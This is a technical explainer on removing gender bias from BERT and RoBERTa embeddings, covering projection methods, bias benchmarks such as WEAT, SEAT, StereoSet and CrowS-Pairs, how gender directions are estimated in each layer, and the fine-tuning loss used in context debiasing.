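# Removing gender from contextual word embeddings by fine-tuning BERT and RoBERTa

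## What does it mean to project gender out of a word's embedding?

Word embeddings are vectors, lists of a few hundred numbers, that language software uses to represent words. Gender debiasing tries to remove stereotyped links between gender and other words, especially professions, from these vectors. A training procedure sets the numbers from large amounts of text, giving similar vectors to words that occur in similar surroundings. It also picks up unintended patterns. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues showed in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) that in embeddings trained on Google News articles, "nurse" is closer to "woman" than to "man", and "doctor" is closer to "man".

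Projecting gender out of the embedding of "nurse" means finding the direction in which feminine and masculine words differ, then subtracting the part of the "nurse" vector that points that way. This takes one line of arithmetic when each word has a single fixed vector. BERT and RoBERTa instead compute a new vector for a word each time it appears, so *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings* (Kaneko and Bollegala, 2021) proposes fine-tuning the model to shrink the gender component. We call this method context debiasing.

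### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Google's BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. Each token gets a starting vector, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's vector using the vectors of all the tokens in the text. The vector a layer produces for a token is called the token's hidden state at that layer. BERT-base has 12 layers, hidden states of 768 numbers and 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). BERT-large has 24 layers, hidden states of 1,024 numbers and 340 million parameters. In BERT-base, the word "nurse" in a single sentence therefore has 12 embeddings in addition to its starting vector, and removing gender requires choosing which of them to change.

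Devlin and colleagues trained BERT as a masked language model. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of them with a blank marker, and adjusted the parameters so that the final hidden state at each picked position predicted the original token. If the training text uses "she" more often than "he" in sentences like "The nurse said that ___ was tired", a model lowers its error by storing that tendency, and the hidden state of "nurse" is one place to store it. The training objective does not distinguish stereotypes from other regularities that help prediction.

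RoBERTa comes from Facebook AI. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) repeated BERT's training with different settings and amounts of data, and concluded that BERT was significantly undertrained. For both models, this first round of training, called pre-training, takes much more computation than the fine-tuning that follows. In fine-tuning, users adapt the pre-trained model to a task such as sentiment classification by training it briefly on labelled examples. Devlin and colleagues report that every fine-tuning result in their paper can be reproduced in an hour or less on a single Cloud TPU, one of Google's machine-learning processors.

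Older embeddings such as word2vec and GloVe are static, meaning that each word has one vector regardless of the sentence. A contextual embedding is the vector that a model gives a word in a particular sentence at a particular layer. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, illustrates the difference with "dog" in two sentences, one about a panda dog on a road and one about a dog with bacon on its back. The word's static vector is the same in both, but its contextual embeddings differ. In BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, Ethayarajh found that embeddings of the same word differ more in the higher layers, and that on average one fixed vector per word could explain less than 5% of the variance in that word's contextual embeddings. A correction computed once for "nurse" would therefore be applied to a vector that changes with the sentence.

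### Subtracting a direction

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries: (a₁, a₂)·(b₁, b₂) = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂. Dividing it by the product of the vectors' lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them, which ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Vectors with an inner product of zero are orthogonal, meaning they are at right angles and neither has a component along the other.

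Let e be the embedding of a profession word and g a gender direction of length one, pointing from masculine to feminine. Hard projection replaces e with

e′ = e − (e·g)g

Suppose that e = (2, 1) and g = (0.6, 0.8). The length of g is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, as the formula requires. The inner product e·g is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the gender component of e is 2g = (1.2, 1.6), and subtracting it leaves e′ = (0.8, −0.6). This vector has no gender component, since e′·g = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The cosine between the word and the gender direction has fallen from 2/√5, about 0.89, which counted as strongly feminine, to zero. Removing one dimension is drastic here because only one remains, but a 768-dimensional embedding still has 767 for everything else.

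Projection guarantees only that e′ has no component along g. If "she" and "he" differed only by a multiple of g, e′ would therefore have the same inner product with both. The part of e orthogonal to g doesn't change. This makes the method appealing, because most of a word's meaning should lie in that part. But features that are only correlated with gender may lie there too, so projection can hide a stereotype without removing it.

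### The static case

Bolukbasi and colleagues developed this method for a word2vec embedding with 300 dimensions. To find g, they took the difference between the vectors in each of ten word pairs, among them "she" and "he", "daughter" and "son", and "Mary" and "John". They used several pairs because the difference within one pair can reflect more than gender. For example, "man" is also an exclamation and a verb, and "grandfather" has a legal sense that "grandmother" lacks. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. One direction explained most of the variation, and they used it as g.

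They then had to decide which words should be neutral. They compiled 218 words that are gendered by dictionary definition and trained a classifier on them to label the rest of the three-million-word vocabulary. This expanded the gendered list to 6,449 words and left all others to be debiased. Kaneko and Bollegala object that if the classifier wrongly labels a stereotyped word as gendered, the word is never debiased. Their concern has some basis. In cross-validation, the classifier's accuracy was about 95% when both classes counted equally, but its F-score, which combines missed words with false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.63.

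The debiasing has two steps. The first, "neutralise", is the hard projection above, after which Bolukbasi and colleagues rescale each vector to length one. Even a neutralised "babysit" can be nearer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", because those two words differ in more than g. The second step, "equalise", therefore gives "grandmother" and "grandfather" the same component outside the gender direction. A milder variant, "soften", looks for a linear transformation that shrinks the gender component of the neutral words while keeping the inner products between all words close to their old values. Context debiasing also combines a term for removing gender with a term for preserving other information.

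Across 327 occupations, the average absolute cosine with g was 0.08, compared with about 0.05 for two random directions in 300 dimensions, so the stereotype is a modest part of each vector. Even so, an occupation's position between "he" and "she" correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped it is. The researchers also used the embedding to generate analogies to "she is to he". Crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 stereotyped before hard debiasing and 6% after it. For "he is to doctor as she is to", the original embedding returned "nurse" and the debiased one "physician". Scores on two word-similarity tests and an analogy test changed by less than half a point. Softening removed less bias. The 6% may understate the remaining bias, because the analogies start from the difference between "she" and "he", which is nearly the direction that the method deleted and so is where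 gender is least likely to remain.

### Why the recipe does not carry over directly

Kaneko and Bollegala give three reasons why projection, as practised on static embeddings, does not transfer to models like BERT.

A static embedding table stores the vector for "nurse" directly, so overwriting its 300 numbers changes only that word. BERT-large instead computes contextual embeddings through 24 layers, using 340 million parameters. These parameters interact and also serve every other word, so it is not obvious which of them make "nurse" feminine.

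The bias in a word's embedding also depends on the surrounding words, so the same word can carry a stereotype in one sentence but not in another. A debiasing method therefore has to take into account the sentences in which a word occurs.

Pre-training is also expensive because it needs clusters of specialised processors, so researchers share finished models and fine-tune them. This expense is a stronger objection to counterfactual data augmentation than to projection, which involves no training. Counterfactual data augmentation swaps the gendered words in the training text and trains the model again on the balanced version.

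Projection is still possible with contextual embeddings. A programmer can remove a gender direction from a hidden state while the model runs, and Dev and colleagues did this in 2020 in BERT's lowest layer, which is uncontextualised. But editing a table of embeddings once is no longer enough. Kaneko and Bollegala fine-tuned the model's parameters instead, using one loss term to reduce gender information in profession words and another to discourage changes to the remaining embeddings.

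### Association tests: WEAT and SEAT

To tell whether any of this works, researchers need a measure of bias. The Word Embedding Association Test, WEAT, comes from Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, who modelled it on the Implicit Association Test of social psychology. It takes two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attributes, A and B. The association of one word w is

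s(w, A, B) = (mean cosine of w with the words in A) − (mean cosine of w with the words in B)

and the effect size is

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

A small example with invented cosines shortens the word sets in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) to X = {math, algebra}, Y = {poetry, literature}, A = {he} and B = {she}. If "math" has a cosine of 0.30 with "he" and 0.20 with "she", its association is the difference, 0.10. Suppose the other associations are 0.02 for "algebra", −0.02 for "poetry" and −0.10 for "literature". The means are then 0.06 for X and −0.06 for Y, and the sample standard deviation of all four associations is 0.083, so the effect size is d = 0.12/0.083 = 1.44. Researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. A negative d would mean the association runs against the stereotype.

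A permutation test measures significance by reshuffling the target words into two equal halves and counting how often chance produces a larger difference. Four words allow only six splits, too few to establish significance, so real tests use more words. Dividing all four associations by ten would shrink both the difference in means and the standard deviation by the same factor, leaving d at 1.44. This means d would not change if a debiasing method weakened every gender association by the same factor.

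*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to models that need sentences as input. Its Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) inserts each word into deliberately bland templates, such as "This is Katie." or "Adam is there.", and applies the WEAT formulas to the sentence vectors. Three of the tests concern gender. SEAT-6 compares male and female names on career and family words, SEAT-7 compares mathematics and the arts on male and female terms, and SEAT-8 does the same for science and the arts. None of the three has a set of professions, so when Kaneko and Bollegala use them to judge a method that trains on profession words, they are testing whether its effect spreads to related words.

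A significant SEAT result is evidence of bias, at least for the words and templates in the test. But May and colleagues warn that SEAT "can detect presence of bias, but not its absence". In their results for BERT-large, for example, the effect on test 6 was a negligible 0.08, although nobody had tried to remove bias from the model. The p-values on the sentence versions of tests 7 and 8, which should behave alike, were 0.00001 and 0.14. They suspected that the templates are less neutral for a model than for a person, or that cosine is a poor measure of similarity in such models.

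The models' geometry supports the suspicion about cosine. Ethayarajh found that contextual embeddings occupy a narrow cone, so even unrelated words have a high cosine similarity. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, put the average cosine between randomly sampled vectors at 0.82 in BERT's final layer and 0.95 in RoBERTa's. They ran ten WEAT tests on seven models before and after rescaling the space so that vectors vary equally in every direction. After rescaling, 12 of the 70 results were no longer significant and 10 others became significant. BERT's effect size on test 8, which covers science and the arts, rose from a non-significant 0.48 to a significant 1.15.

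That one case shows that an association can be present despite a null result. It doesn't support a broader conclusion, because it was the only one of nine gender results for BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 to become significant. Ono and colleagues also tested averaged word vectors rather than SEAT's sentences. The rescaling brought BERT's cosines closer to human similarity judgements for words but further from them for sentences.

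### Tests of what the model predicts

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs leave distances between vectors aside and look at which sentences a model finds probable. Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, had crowd workers in the United States write 16,995 items about gender, profession, race and religion. In half of them the model fills a blank. "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys" comes with a stereotyped option ("soft"), an anti-stereotyped one ("determined") and a meaningless one ("fish"). In the other half it picks a follow-up sentence. The stereotype score ss is the percentage of items in which the stereotyped option beats the anti-stereotyped one, with 50 as the ideal. The language modelling score lms is the percentage in which a meaningful option beats the meaningless one, with 100 as the ideal. A combined score joins them:

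icat = lms × min(ss, 100 − ss) / 50

A model with an lms of 80 and an ss of 60 gets 80 × 40/50 = 64. The score combines the two because a model that guesses at random has a perfect ss of 50, and only its lms shows that it is guessing. Even for a competent model, an ss of 50 can mean that strong preferences in opposite directions cancel out. The benchmark also does not locate the bias inside the model, as *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) points out, so it cannot show which layer a debiasing method should change.

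*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) consists of 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention. In one pair, the first sentence calls an important discovery surprising from a "female astrophysicist" and the second calls it surprising from a "male" one. The scoring hides each shared word in turn, leaving the differing words visible, and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives the hidden words. Nangia and colleagues designed it this way because StereoSet's scoring compares the probabilities of the differing words, so a word can score higher simply because it is common. The result is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyped sentence scores higher, again with 50 as the ideal. BERT-base scored 60.5 and RoBERTa-large 64.1; on gender alone they scored 58.0 and 57.3.

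Nangia and colleagues also had annotators check samples of both datasets, and 80% of CrowS-Pairs items passed, compared with 62% of StereoSet's. They were judging a rival dataset, and Nadeem and colleagues had kept only items that most of their own validators agreed on, but the frequency problem is real either way. CrowS-Pairs also has weaknesses. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes that its short, standalone sentences miss bias that builds up over a longer text. Its stereotypes are also American. Its main score has no counterpart to StereoSet's lms, so a debiasing method that damaged the model badly would push the score towards 50. Only 262 pairs concern gender, so a score near 50 has a standard error of about three points, and a fall from 58 to 55 could be chance.

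### A test of what the model can still do

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) is a set of nine English tasks assembled from existing datasets, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive, whether two sentences mean the same, or whether one follows from another. Researchers fine-tune a model on each task and average the scores. GLUE does not measure bias, but researchers who debias models treat a fall in that average as a sign that debiasing has damaged the model. Kaneko and Bollegala use five of the nine tasks, chosen for their smaller training sets so that fine-tuning would change the debiased model as little as possible.

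Scores on WNLI, one of the five tasks, deserve suspicion. The task is to work out what a pronoun refers to, and it has 634 training examples and 146 test examples. Kaneko and Bollegala report scores on its development set, which repeats some training sentences with the opposite answer, so a model that memorises its training data gets those items wrong. A change in the WNLI score can move the five-task average by several points while providing almost no evidence of how much meaning a model has kept.

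## How is a gender direction found in each layer of a transformer?

To find a gender direction in one layer of a transformer such as BERT or RoBERTa, researchers first average each gendered word's embeddings in that layer over many sentences. This gives them one vector for "she", one for "he", and one for each of the other words. There are several ways to calculate a direction from these vectors, and they do not always give the same result.

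### One vector per word and layer

Kaneko and Bollegala start from lists of feminine attribute words, such as "she", "woman" and "her", and masculine ones, such as "he", "man" and "him". They search a corpus of news commentary for sentences that contain exactly one of these words, such as "The minister said he would resign". They exclude sentences like "She thanked her brother" because each layer mixes information between tokens, so the embedding of "brother" would include some information from "she". The search yields 11,023 feminine sentences and 42,489 masculine ones.

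They run each sentence through the model and read off the hidden state of the attribute word at layer i. Where the word consists of several sub-tokens, they average the hidden states of the pieces. Then they average over sentences:

vᵢ(a) = (1/|Ω(a)|) × the sum of Eᵢ(a, x) over all sentences x in Ω(a)

Here, a is an attribute word, Ω(a) is the set of sentences that contain it, |Ω(a)| is the number of those sentences, and Eᵢ(a, x) is the embedding of a in sentence x at layer i. In a 12-layer model, each attribute word has 12 averaged vectors, one per layer.

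The averaging step comes from Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, who found in five models that pooling over many contexts gives much better word vectors. Vectors made by feeding in the word alone, which takes less computation, do very badly on the standard tests for static embeddings, according to *Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings Using Contextual Embedding Models* (2021). The paper notes that these models are never trained on isolated words.

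Averaging cancels only the effects of context that vary at random. If "he" appears mostly in sentences about presidents and central bankers, and "she" does not, their averages will differ in topic as well as gender, however many sentences are used. The surplus of masculine sentences doesn't directly bias vᵢ(a), because each word is averaged separately, but it means the averages for feminine words are based on less text.

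### From word vectors to a direction

In context debiasing, Kaneko and Bollegala keep a separate averaged vector for each attribute word and penalise the overlap between a profession word's vector and each of these, so they never compute a single gender direction. Most other methods combine the attribute words' vectors into one direction per layer, usually in one of three ways.

The simplest is the difference of means. If μ_F is the mean of the feminine vectors at a layer and μ_M the mean of the masculine ones, then

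g = (μ_F − μ_M) / ‖μ_F − μ_M‖

where the double bars stand for length. The two lists need not be equally long or form pairs, so first names will do as well as "she" and "he".

Principal component analysis (PCA) does need pairs. For each pair j, such as "she" and "he", take the difference dⱼ = vᵢ(fⱼ) − vᵢ(mⱼ). The gender direction is the unit vector g that maximises

(d₁·g)² + (d₂·g)² + … + (dₙ·g)²

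Bolukbasi and colleagues used PCA on pair differences for static embeddings. PCA software normally subtracts the mean of the data first, which removes what the pairs have in common. Suppose that three pairs have the differences (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, −1), with gender on the first axis. The formula above correctly gives g = (1, 0). Subtracting the mean, (2, 0), leaves (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the top component is (0, 1), which is unrelated to gender. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) describes a version that avoids this by flipping the sign of each difference at random, so that the mean tends towards zero.

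The third way is to train a linear classifier to separate feminine from masculine vectors. It learns a vector w and a number b such that w·v + b is positive for feminine words and negative for masculine ones. The gender direction g is w divided by its length. The classifier is often a support vector machine (SVM), which picks the boundary with the widest gap between the two groups.

All three estimates would coincide if every pair differed by the same vector and the words within each gender varied only at right angles to it. Real pairs don't meet these conditions, so the estimates differ. PCA squares the differences, so one unusual pair can dominate the result. If the third difference in the example grows to (2, −8), the cosine with the true gender axis falls to 0.65 for the difference of means and to 0.24 for the PCA direction. A few dozen words in 768 dimensions are almost always separable,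 even under randomly assigned labels, so a classifier's perfect score on its training words is no evidence that it has found gender.

Rathore, Dev and colleagues (2021), in *VERB*, compared the estimators on static embeddings. They derived each direction from first names such as "Jack" and "Susan". Because names do not come in pairs, they ran PCA on the word vectors themselves. They then projected out each direction and measured the remaining bias with three tests. Their version of WEAT used stereotyped adjectives. The coherence test checks whether occupations rank in the same order by similarity to the masculine mean as by similarity to the feminine mean. The inference test counts how often a classifier correctly finds that a sentence about, say, a doctor neither implies nor contradicts the same sentence about a man or a woman.

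| Direction removed | WEAT (ideal 0) | Coherence (ideal 1) | Inference (ideal 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.587 | 0.773 | 0.297 |
| PCA | 1.170 | 0.905 | 0.346 |
| Difference of means | 1.102 | 0.912 | 0.379 |
| Linear classifier | 0.951 | 0.872 | 0.383 |

The classifier did best on two measures and worst on the other, so the choice of estimator depends partly on the choice of test. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (Xiao and Li, 2026) compares estimators on contextual embeddings, but for the grammatical gender of Spanish and French nouns. On a score that rewards removing grammatical gender from nouns while keeping the distinction between male and female occupation terms, the difference of means reached 0.87, an SVM 0.77 and linear discriminant analysis, another classifier, 0.58. Xiao and Li suggest that averaging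 evens out noise that classifiers are sensitive to. That is plausible for social gender too, but the ranking would need to be tested there.

### The part that all embeddings share

In a contextual model, the averaged vectors of "she" and "he" are nearly the same because all embeddings lie in a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy. Ethayarajh measured anisotropy as the average cosine similarity between 1,000 sampled word occurrences at each layer of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. The average was well above zero in every layer after the input and generally increased in later layers. In GPT-2, it was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. The pattern was less regular in BERT, where the average was higher in the second-to-last layer than in the last.

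In a simplified picture, each embedding is a large shared vector plus a smaller part of its own. In a layer with three dimensions, one for the shared part, one for gender and one for everything else, "she" might be (10, 1, 0), "he" (10, −1, 0) and "nurse" (10, 0.5, 2). The cosine between "she" and "he" is 99/101, or about 0.98, although their gender components are opposite. The inner product of "nurse" with "she" is 100.5 and with "he" 99.5, and the shared part contributes 100 to each.

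Subtracting "he" from "she" cancels the part they share and gives (0, 2, 0). Projecting this direction out of "nurse" leaves (10, 0, 2), which overlaps equally with both pronouns. Making "nurse" orthogonal to "she" and to "he" separately is a much stronger condition, and leaves only (0, 0, 2), a fifth of the original length. Context debiasing pushes towards this stronger condition because it penalises overlap with the attribute vectors themselves. In an anisotropic layer, much of its penalty may therefore have nothing to do with gender, and the result depends a good deal on the term that keeps the embeddings close to their original values.

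Taking a difference removes the shared vector from the direction but not from the profession words. Unless the shared vector is at right angles to g, it adds the same constant to every word's gender score, so a score of zero no longer means neutral. Schuster, Dinisor and colleagues (2024), in *Profiling Bias in LLMs*, found this problem with directions for warmth and competence, which they built by averaging over contexts and subtracting one group's mean from the other's. In GPT-Neo, a small generative model, the sign of a word's score correctly showed whether the word expressed high or low competence only 33% of the time. Moving the cut-off from zero to the average score raised accuracy to 71%. Accuracy for BERT was 83% without any correction, so the size of the problem varies a lot between models.

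The embeddings also share more structure than one constant vector. *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) reports that the two directions along which BERT embeddings vary most encode word frequency to a significant degree. Masculine attribute words are more common than feminine ones in many corpora, including the news commentary used for context debiasing, so the difference between feminine and masculine means could partly reflect frequency. Subtracting that difference from the embedding of "nurse" would then change frequency information as well as gender.

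### Going through BERT layer by layer

In *Investigating Gender Bias in BERT*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and Poria (2021) searched for a gender direction in each of BERT-base's 12 layers and in layer 0, the starting vectors. They put eleven feminine words into one text and their masculine counterparts into an otherwise identical one, subtracted the two texts' vectors position by position, and ran PCA on the differences. The neutral words contribute too, because from layer 1 onwards their vectors vary with the gender of the words around them. Surrounding each gendered word with others of the same gender should make the differences mostly about gender. But a direction found this way comes from a single context, whereas Kaneko and Bollegala's vᵢ(a) averages over many.

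Bhardwaj and colleagues tested a direction by projecting words onto it and looking for a threshold that separated feminine words from masculine ones. They set the threshold using 222 words of each gender and tested it on 404 feminine and 595 masculine words. The first principal component separated the two groups well in every layer, and the second did about as well in the middle layers. The first component of each layer was also close to that of layer 0, which suggests that much of the gender information comes from the starting vectors and passes to later layers.

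In the middle layers, the second component also overlapped more with the layer-0 direction. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that it adds hardly any new gender information. Even if that is right, subtracting only the first component could leave part of the layer-0 direction behind. Two components of the same layer are orthogonal, so they cannot both have a cosine above 0.71 with that direction. If both overlap with it, each captures only part of it.

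Their algorithm deals with this by removing gender before it can spread:

1. Compute the layer-0 vectors of both texts, run PCA on the differences and store the first component as P₀.
2. Project P₀ out of every vector in both texts.
3. Feed the projected vectors into layer 1, run PCA on the new differences and store P₁.
4. Project out P₁, and continue in the same way up to layer 12.

This gives one direction per layer. The later directions resemble P₀ much less than before, as expected if each captures only the gender information left after the earlier projections. Bhardwaj and colleagues debias new text by running BERT with the same projections after every layer, without changing its parameters.

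They tested the result with small networks trained on BERT's output to rate the intensity of emotions in tweets. They gave these networks pairs of sentences that differ only in a person's gender, such as "my mother" or "my father" feeling angry. With the original final-layer embeddings, the anger ratings were higher for the male version in 366 of 385 comparisons. After projection this fell to 212, while the correlation with the correct ratings on tweets stayed at 0.63. In comparisons where the female version scored higher, the average gap shrank from 0.040 to 0.014 for joy but rose from 0.007 to 0.012 for anger. There were also many more such comparisons for anger after projection.

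Some gender information remained after projection. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained classifiers to label single words as male, female or neutral. With final-layer embeddings, 87% of the misclassified neutral words were labelled male. Projection reduced this to 68%, still well above an even split.

### Checking a direction in newer models

In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) adapted the PCA method to four generative models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They used nine of Bolukbasi and colleagues' ten word pairs, leaving out the pair "Mary" and "John" because they planned to test the direction on first names.

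Their handling of context addresses the problem of topic. For each gendered word they took 3,000 Wikipedia sentences and made a copy of each with all gendered words swapped, which gave 6,000 contexts. "She" and "he" therefore appear in matching sentences, and a difference in subject matter largely cancels. They averaged over sub-tokens and contexts, as Kaneko and Bollegala do, and subtracted from each word the midpoint of its pair:

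w − cⱼ, where cⱼ = (w_F + w_M)/2

This leaves one word with half the pair difference and the other with the negative of that half. The mean is then exactly zero, so PCA software subtracts nothing and the problem described above does not occur. The first component, taken as the gender direction, captured 32 to 42% of the variance, compared with 18% for random word pairs in Llama.

They then checked the gender direction on 470 first names that they had not used to find it. They inserted each name into the same 240 Wikipedia sentences and averaged its embeddings. They then trained two logistic regressions on 70% of the names to predict whether most people with a given name are women. One used the whole averaged embedding, and the other used only its inner product with the gender direction.

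| Model | Whole embedding | Gender direction only | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.5% | 75.2% | 47.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.0% | 67.8% | 55.2% |
| OLMo-7B | 76.6% | 80.6% | 56.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65.7% | 70.6% | 55.6% |

A single number did about as well as the whole embedding in Llama and better in two other models. Since that number cannot contain more information than the embedding it comes from, the whole-embedding classifier probably overfit, having only about 330 names to learn thousands of weights, one for each dimension. The whole-embedding scores are therefore not an upper limit. The result shows that a direction found from pronouns and nouns carries over to names, which is better evidence than separating the words that defined it, but it does not prove that all gender information lies along g. In Mistral, the direction scored six points lower than the whole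 embedding, and neither the second component nor the average of the first two did better.

A name's position along the gender direction also depends on context. An and colleagues found that mentioning a mostly female occupation, such as nursing, shifts a name's embedding towards the feminine end, while mentioning a mostly male one shifts it towards the masculine end. But they found only a limited correlation between these positions and the models' biased predictions of people's occupations. They conclude that biased behaviour is still difficult to detect reliably from the internal direction.

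### Word lists, corpora and what the direction is for

Two teams can use the same method and get different results because they start from different words. *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), a reproduction study, compared word lists that various papers had used for the same category and found that the bias they measured was highly inconsistent. Bommasani and colleagues also found that methods of estimating bias in word embeddings disagreed dramatically. The type of sentence also matters. Xiao and Li removed slightly more grammatical gender with directions from fixed templates than with directions from Wikipedia sentences, in all six combinations of language and model.

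It also matters whether the differences come from gendered words or from the occupations themselves. In *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019), Zhao and colleagues studied ELMo, an older contextual model. They took 400 sentences containing gendered words, swapped the gender and measured how the embeddings of the occupation words changed. PCA on these changes gave two main components, whereas static embeddings have one. One seemed to reflect the gender stated in the sentence and the other the gender associated with the occupation. Removing both would neutralise "nurse" but also weaken the link between "the nurse" and "he" in a sentence about a male nurse.

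A clear gender direction may also have little influence on what a model does. In *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings* (2019), Dev and colleagues averaged ELMo's embeddings over a million sentences and found a well-defined gender direction in each of its three layers. Projecting out the gender direction in all three layers barely changed the bias on an inference task, and often changed the bias less than projecting out a random direction did.

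## How does fine-tuning separate profession words from gender while protecting meaning?

In context debiasing, Kaneko and Bollegala fine-tune the model to minimise a loss with two terms. The alignment penalty grows with the overlap between profession words and attribute words, and the semantic regulariser grows as embeddings move away from their values in the original model.

### Word lists and sentences

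The method needs word lists and ordinary text but no labelled examples. The 223 feminine and 223 masculine attribute words come from *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* by Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018). The 166 stereotyped professions come from *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, an earlier paper on static embeddings by Kaneko and Bollegala (2019), who took the list from Bolukbasi and colleagues.

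For each profession word t, Kaneko and Bollegala collect the set Ω(t) of sentences that contain it. Together these sets contain 34,148 sentences of news commentary, in addition to the feminine and masculine sentences used for the attribute vectors. The researchers drop sentences longer than 128 tokens from the training data and set aside 1,000 sentences of each of the three types as development data.

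A sentence may not contain two attribute words or two profession words, but the published definitions allow one of each. "The nurse said she was tired" therefore counts both as a profession sentence, in which training should remove gender from "nurse", and as an attribute sentence, in which training should leave every word unchanged.

### The alignment penalty

At layer i, the penalty is

Lᵢ = the sum of (vᵢ(a)·Eᵢ(t, x))² over all profession words t, all sentences x in Ω(t) and all attribute words a

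Eᵢ(t, x) is the embedding of the profession word in one sentence, while vᵢ(a) is the attribute word's embedding averaged over all its sentences. The formula therefore compares "nurse" in each sentence with the averaged embedding of each attribute word, such as "she" or "he". Squaring the inner products stops positive and negative values from cancelling. With 446 attribute words and about 33,000 profession sentences left for training, the sum for one layer has up to 15 million terms.

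The penalty Lᵢ is zero only if every profession embedding is orthogonal to every attribute vector. Training lowers the penalty gradually, without a guarantee of reaching zero. It includes no projection step, although Kaneko and Bollegala describe removing bias "via an orthogonal projection".

The attribute vectors can also change during fine-tuning. Each vᵢ(a) depends on the model's current parameters, so the average for "she" changes slightly with each update. For static embeddings, Zhao et al. and Kaneko and Bollegala both kept the gender direction fixed during each epoch (one pass through the training data) and estimated it again before the next. The paper on context debiasing does not specify when the attribute vectors are recomputed.

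### The semantic regulariser

A model could satisfy the alignment penalty by destroying its embeddings, since a vector of zeros is orthogonal to everything. The second term discourages this:

L_reg = the sum of ‖Eᵢ(w, x; θ) − Eᵢ(w, x; θ_pre)‖² over all attribute sentences x, all words w in x and all layers i

Here, θ stands for the current parameters and θ_pre for those of the original model. The sum covers every word of an attribute sentence at every layer, so "The minister said he would resign" contributes 6 × 12 = 72 squared distances in BERT-base.

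The regulariser also keeps the attribute vectors close to their original values, because it covers the sentences they come from. Without it, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the vectors for "she" and "he" without changing "nurse". The protection is uneven because about four in five attribute sentences are masculine, so most of the regulariser's terms come from text about men.

The total loss is a weighted sum:

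L = αLᵢ + βL_reg, with α + β = 1

Kaneko and Bollegala set α = 0.2 and β = 0.8.

### How the gradient changes the model

The gradient of a loss is the direction in which it rises fastest, and training moves the parameters a small step the opposite way. Consider first what the penalty does to a single profession embedding e. The gradient of (v·e)² with respect to e is

2(v·e)v

A step against the gradient therefore moves e along the attribute vector v, away from v if their overlap is positive and towards v if it is negative. The step grows with the size of the overlap. When there are many attribute words, their gradients add up.

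The regulariser's gradient with respect to an embedding is twice the embedding's displacement from its original value, so a step against this gradient pulls the embedding back. Before the first update, the original and fine-tuned models are identical and this pull is zero, so the penalty alone determines the first step. The regulariser takes effect only once embeddings in attribute sentences have moved.

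Training can change e only by changing the parameters that compute it. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, works out how each parameter contributed to e, and training adjusts the parameters accordingly. Because the same parameters compute the embeddings of all other words, a change that makes "nurse" less feminine may also shift "she" or "minister" in an attribute sentence, and the regulariser then penalises that shift. The regulariser can protect words in sentences it does not cover only because they share these parameters.

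### Six settings

A 12-layer model has 12 versions of Lᵢ, and it is not obvious which to minimise. Kaneko and Bollegala tried penalising only the first layer, only the last layer, or all layers, each with two versions of the penalty, giving six settings. Token-level debiasing applies the penalty only to the profession word, as in the formula for Lᵢ. Sentence-level debiasing applies it to every word in a profession sentence, replacing Eᵢ(t, x) with Eᵢ(w, x) and summing over all words w in x.

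Backpropagation runs from the penalised layer down to the input, so the choice of layer determines which parameters the penalty can change. A penalty on the last layer can change the whole model, but it constrains only the final embeddings, and the layers in between may stay as gendered as before. A penalty on the first layer changes only that layer and the starting vectors. The regulariser, which covers all layers in every setting, then pulls the later layers back towards their original output.

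In "The nurse said she was tired", sentence-level debiasing penalises the overlap between "she" and the average vector of "she", even though the regulariser protects "she" in that same sentence. Kaneko and Bollegala found that token-level debiasing of all layers worked best overall. They suggest that it updates the profession word more directly, whereas the sentence-level loss also adds up the overlaps of all the other words.

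This setting became the standard. *Debiasing isn't enough!* (Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki, 2022) applied it to seven masked language models using the public code, its default settings and the same news corpus. *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models in Downstream Tasks is Underestimated* (Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki, 2023) also used the original settings and word lists.

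### Tuning on SEAT-6

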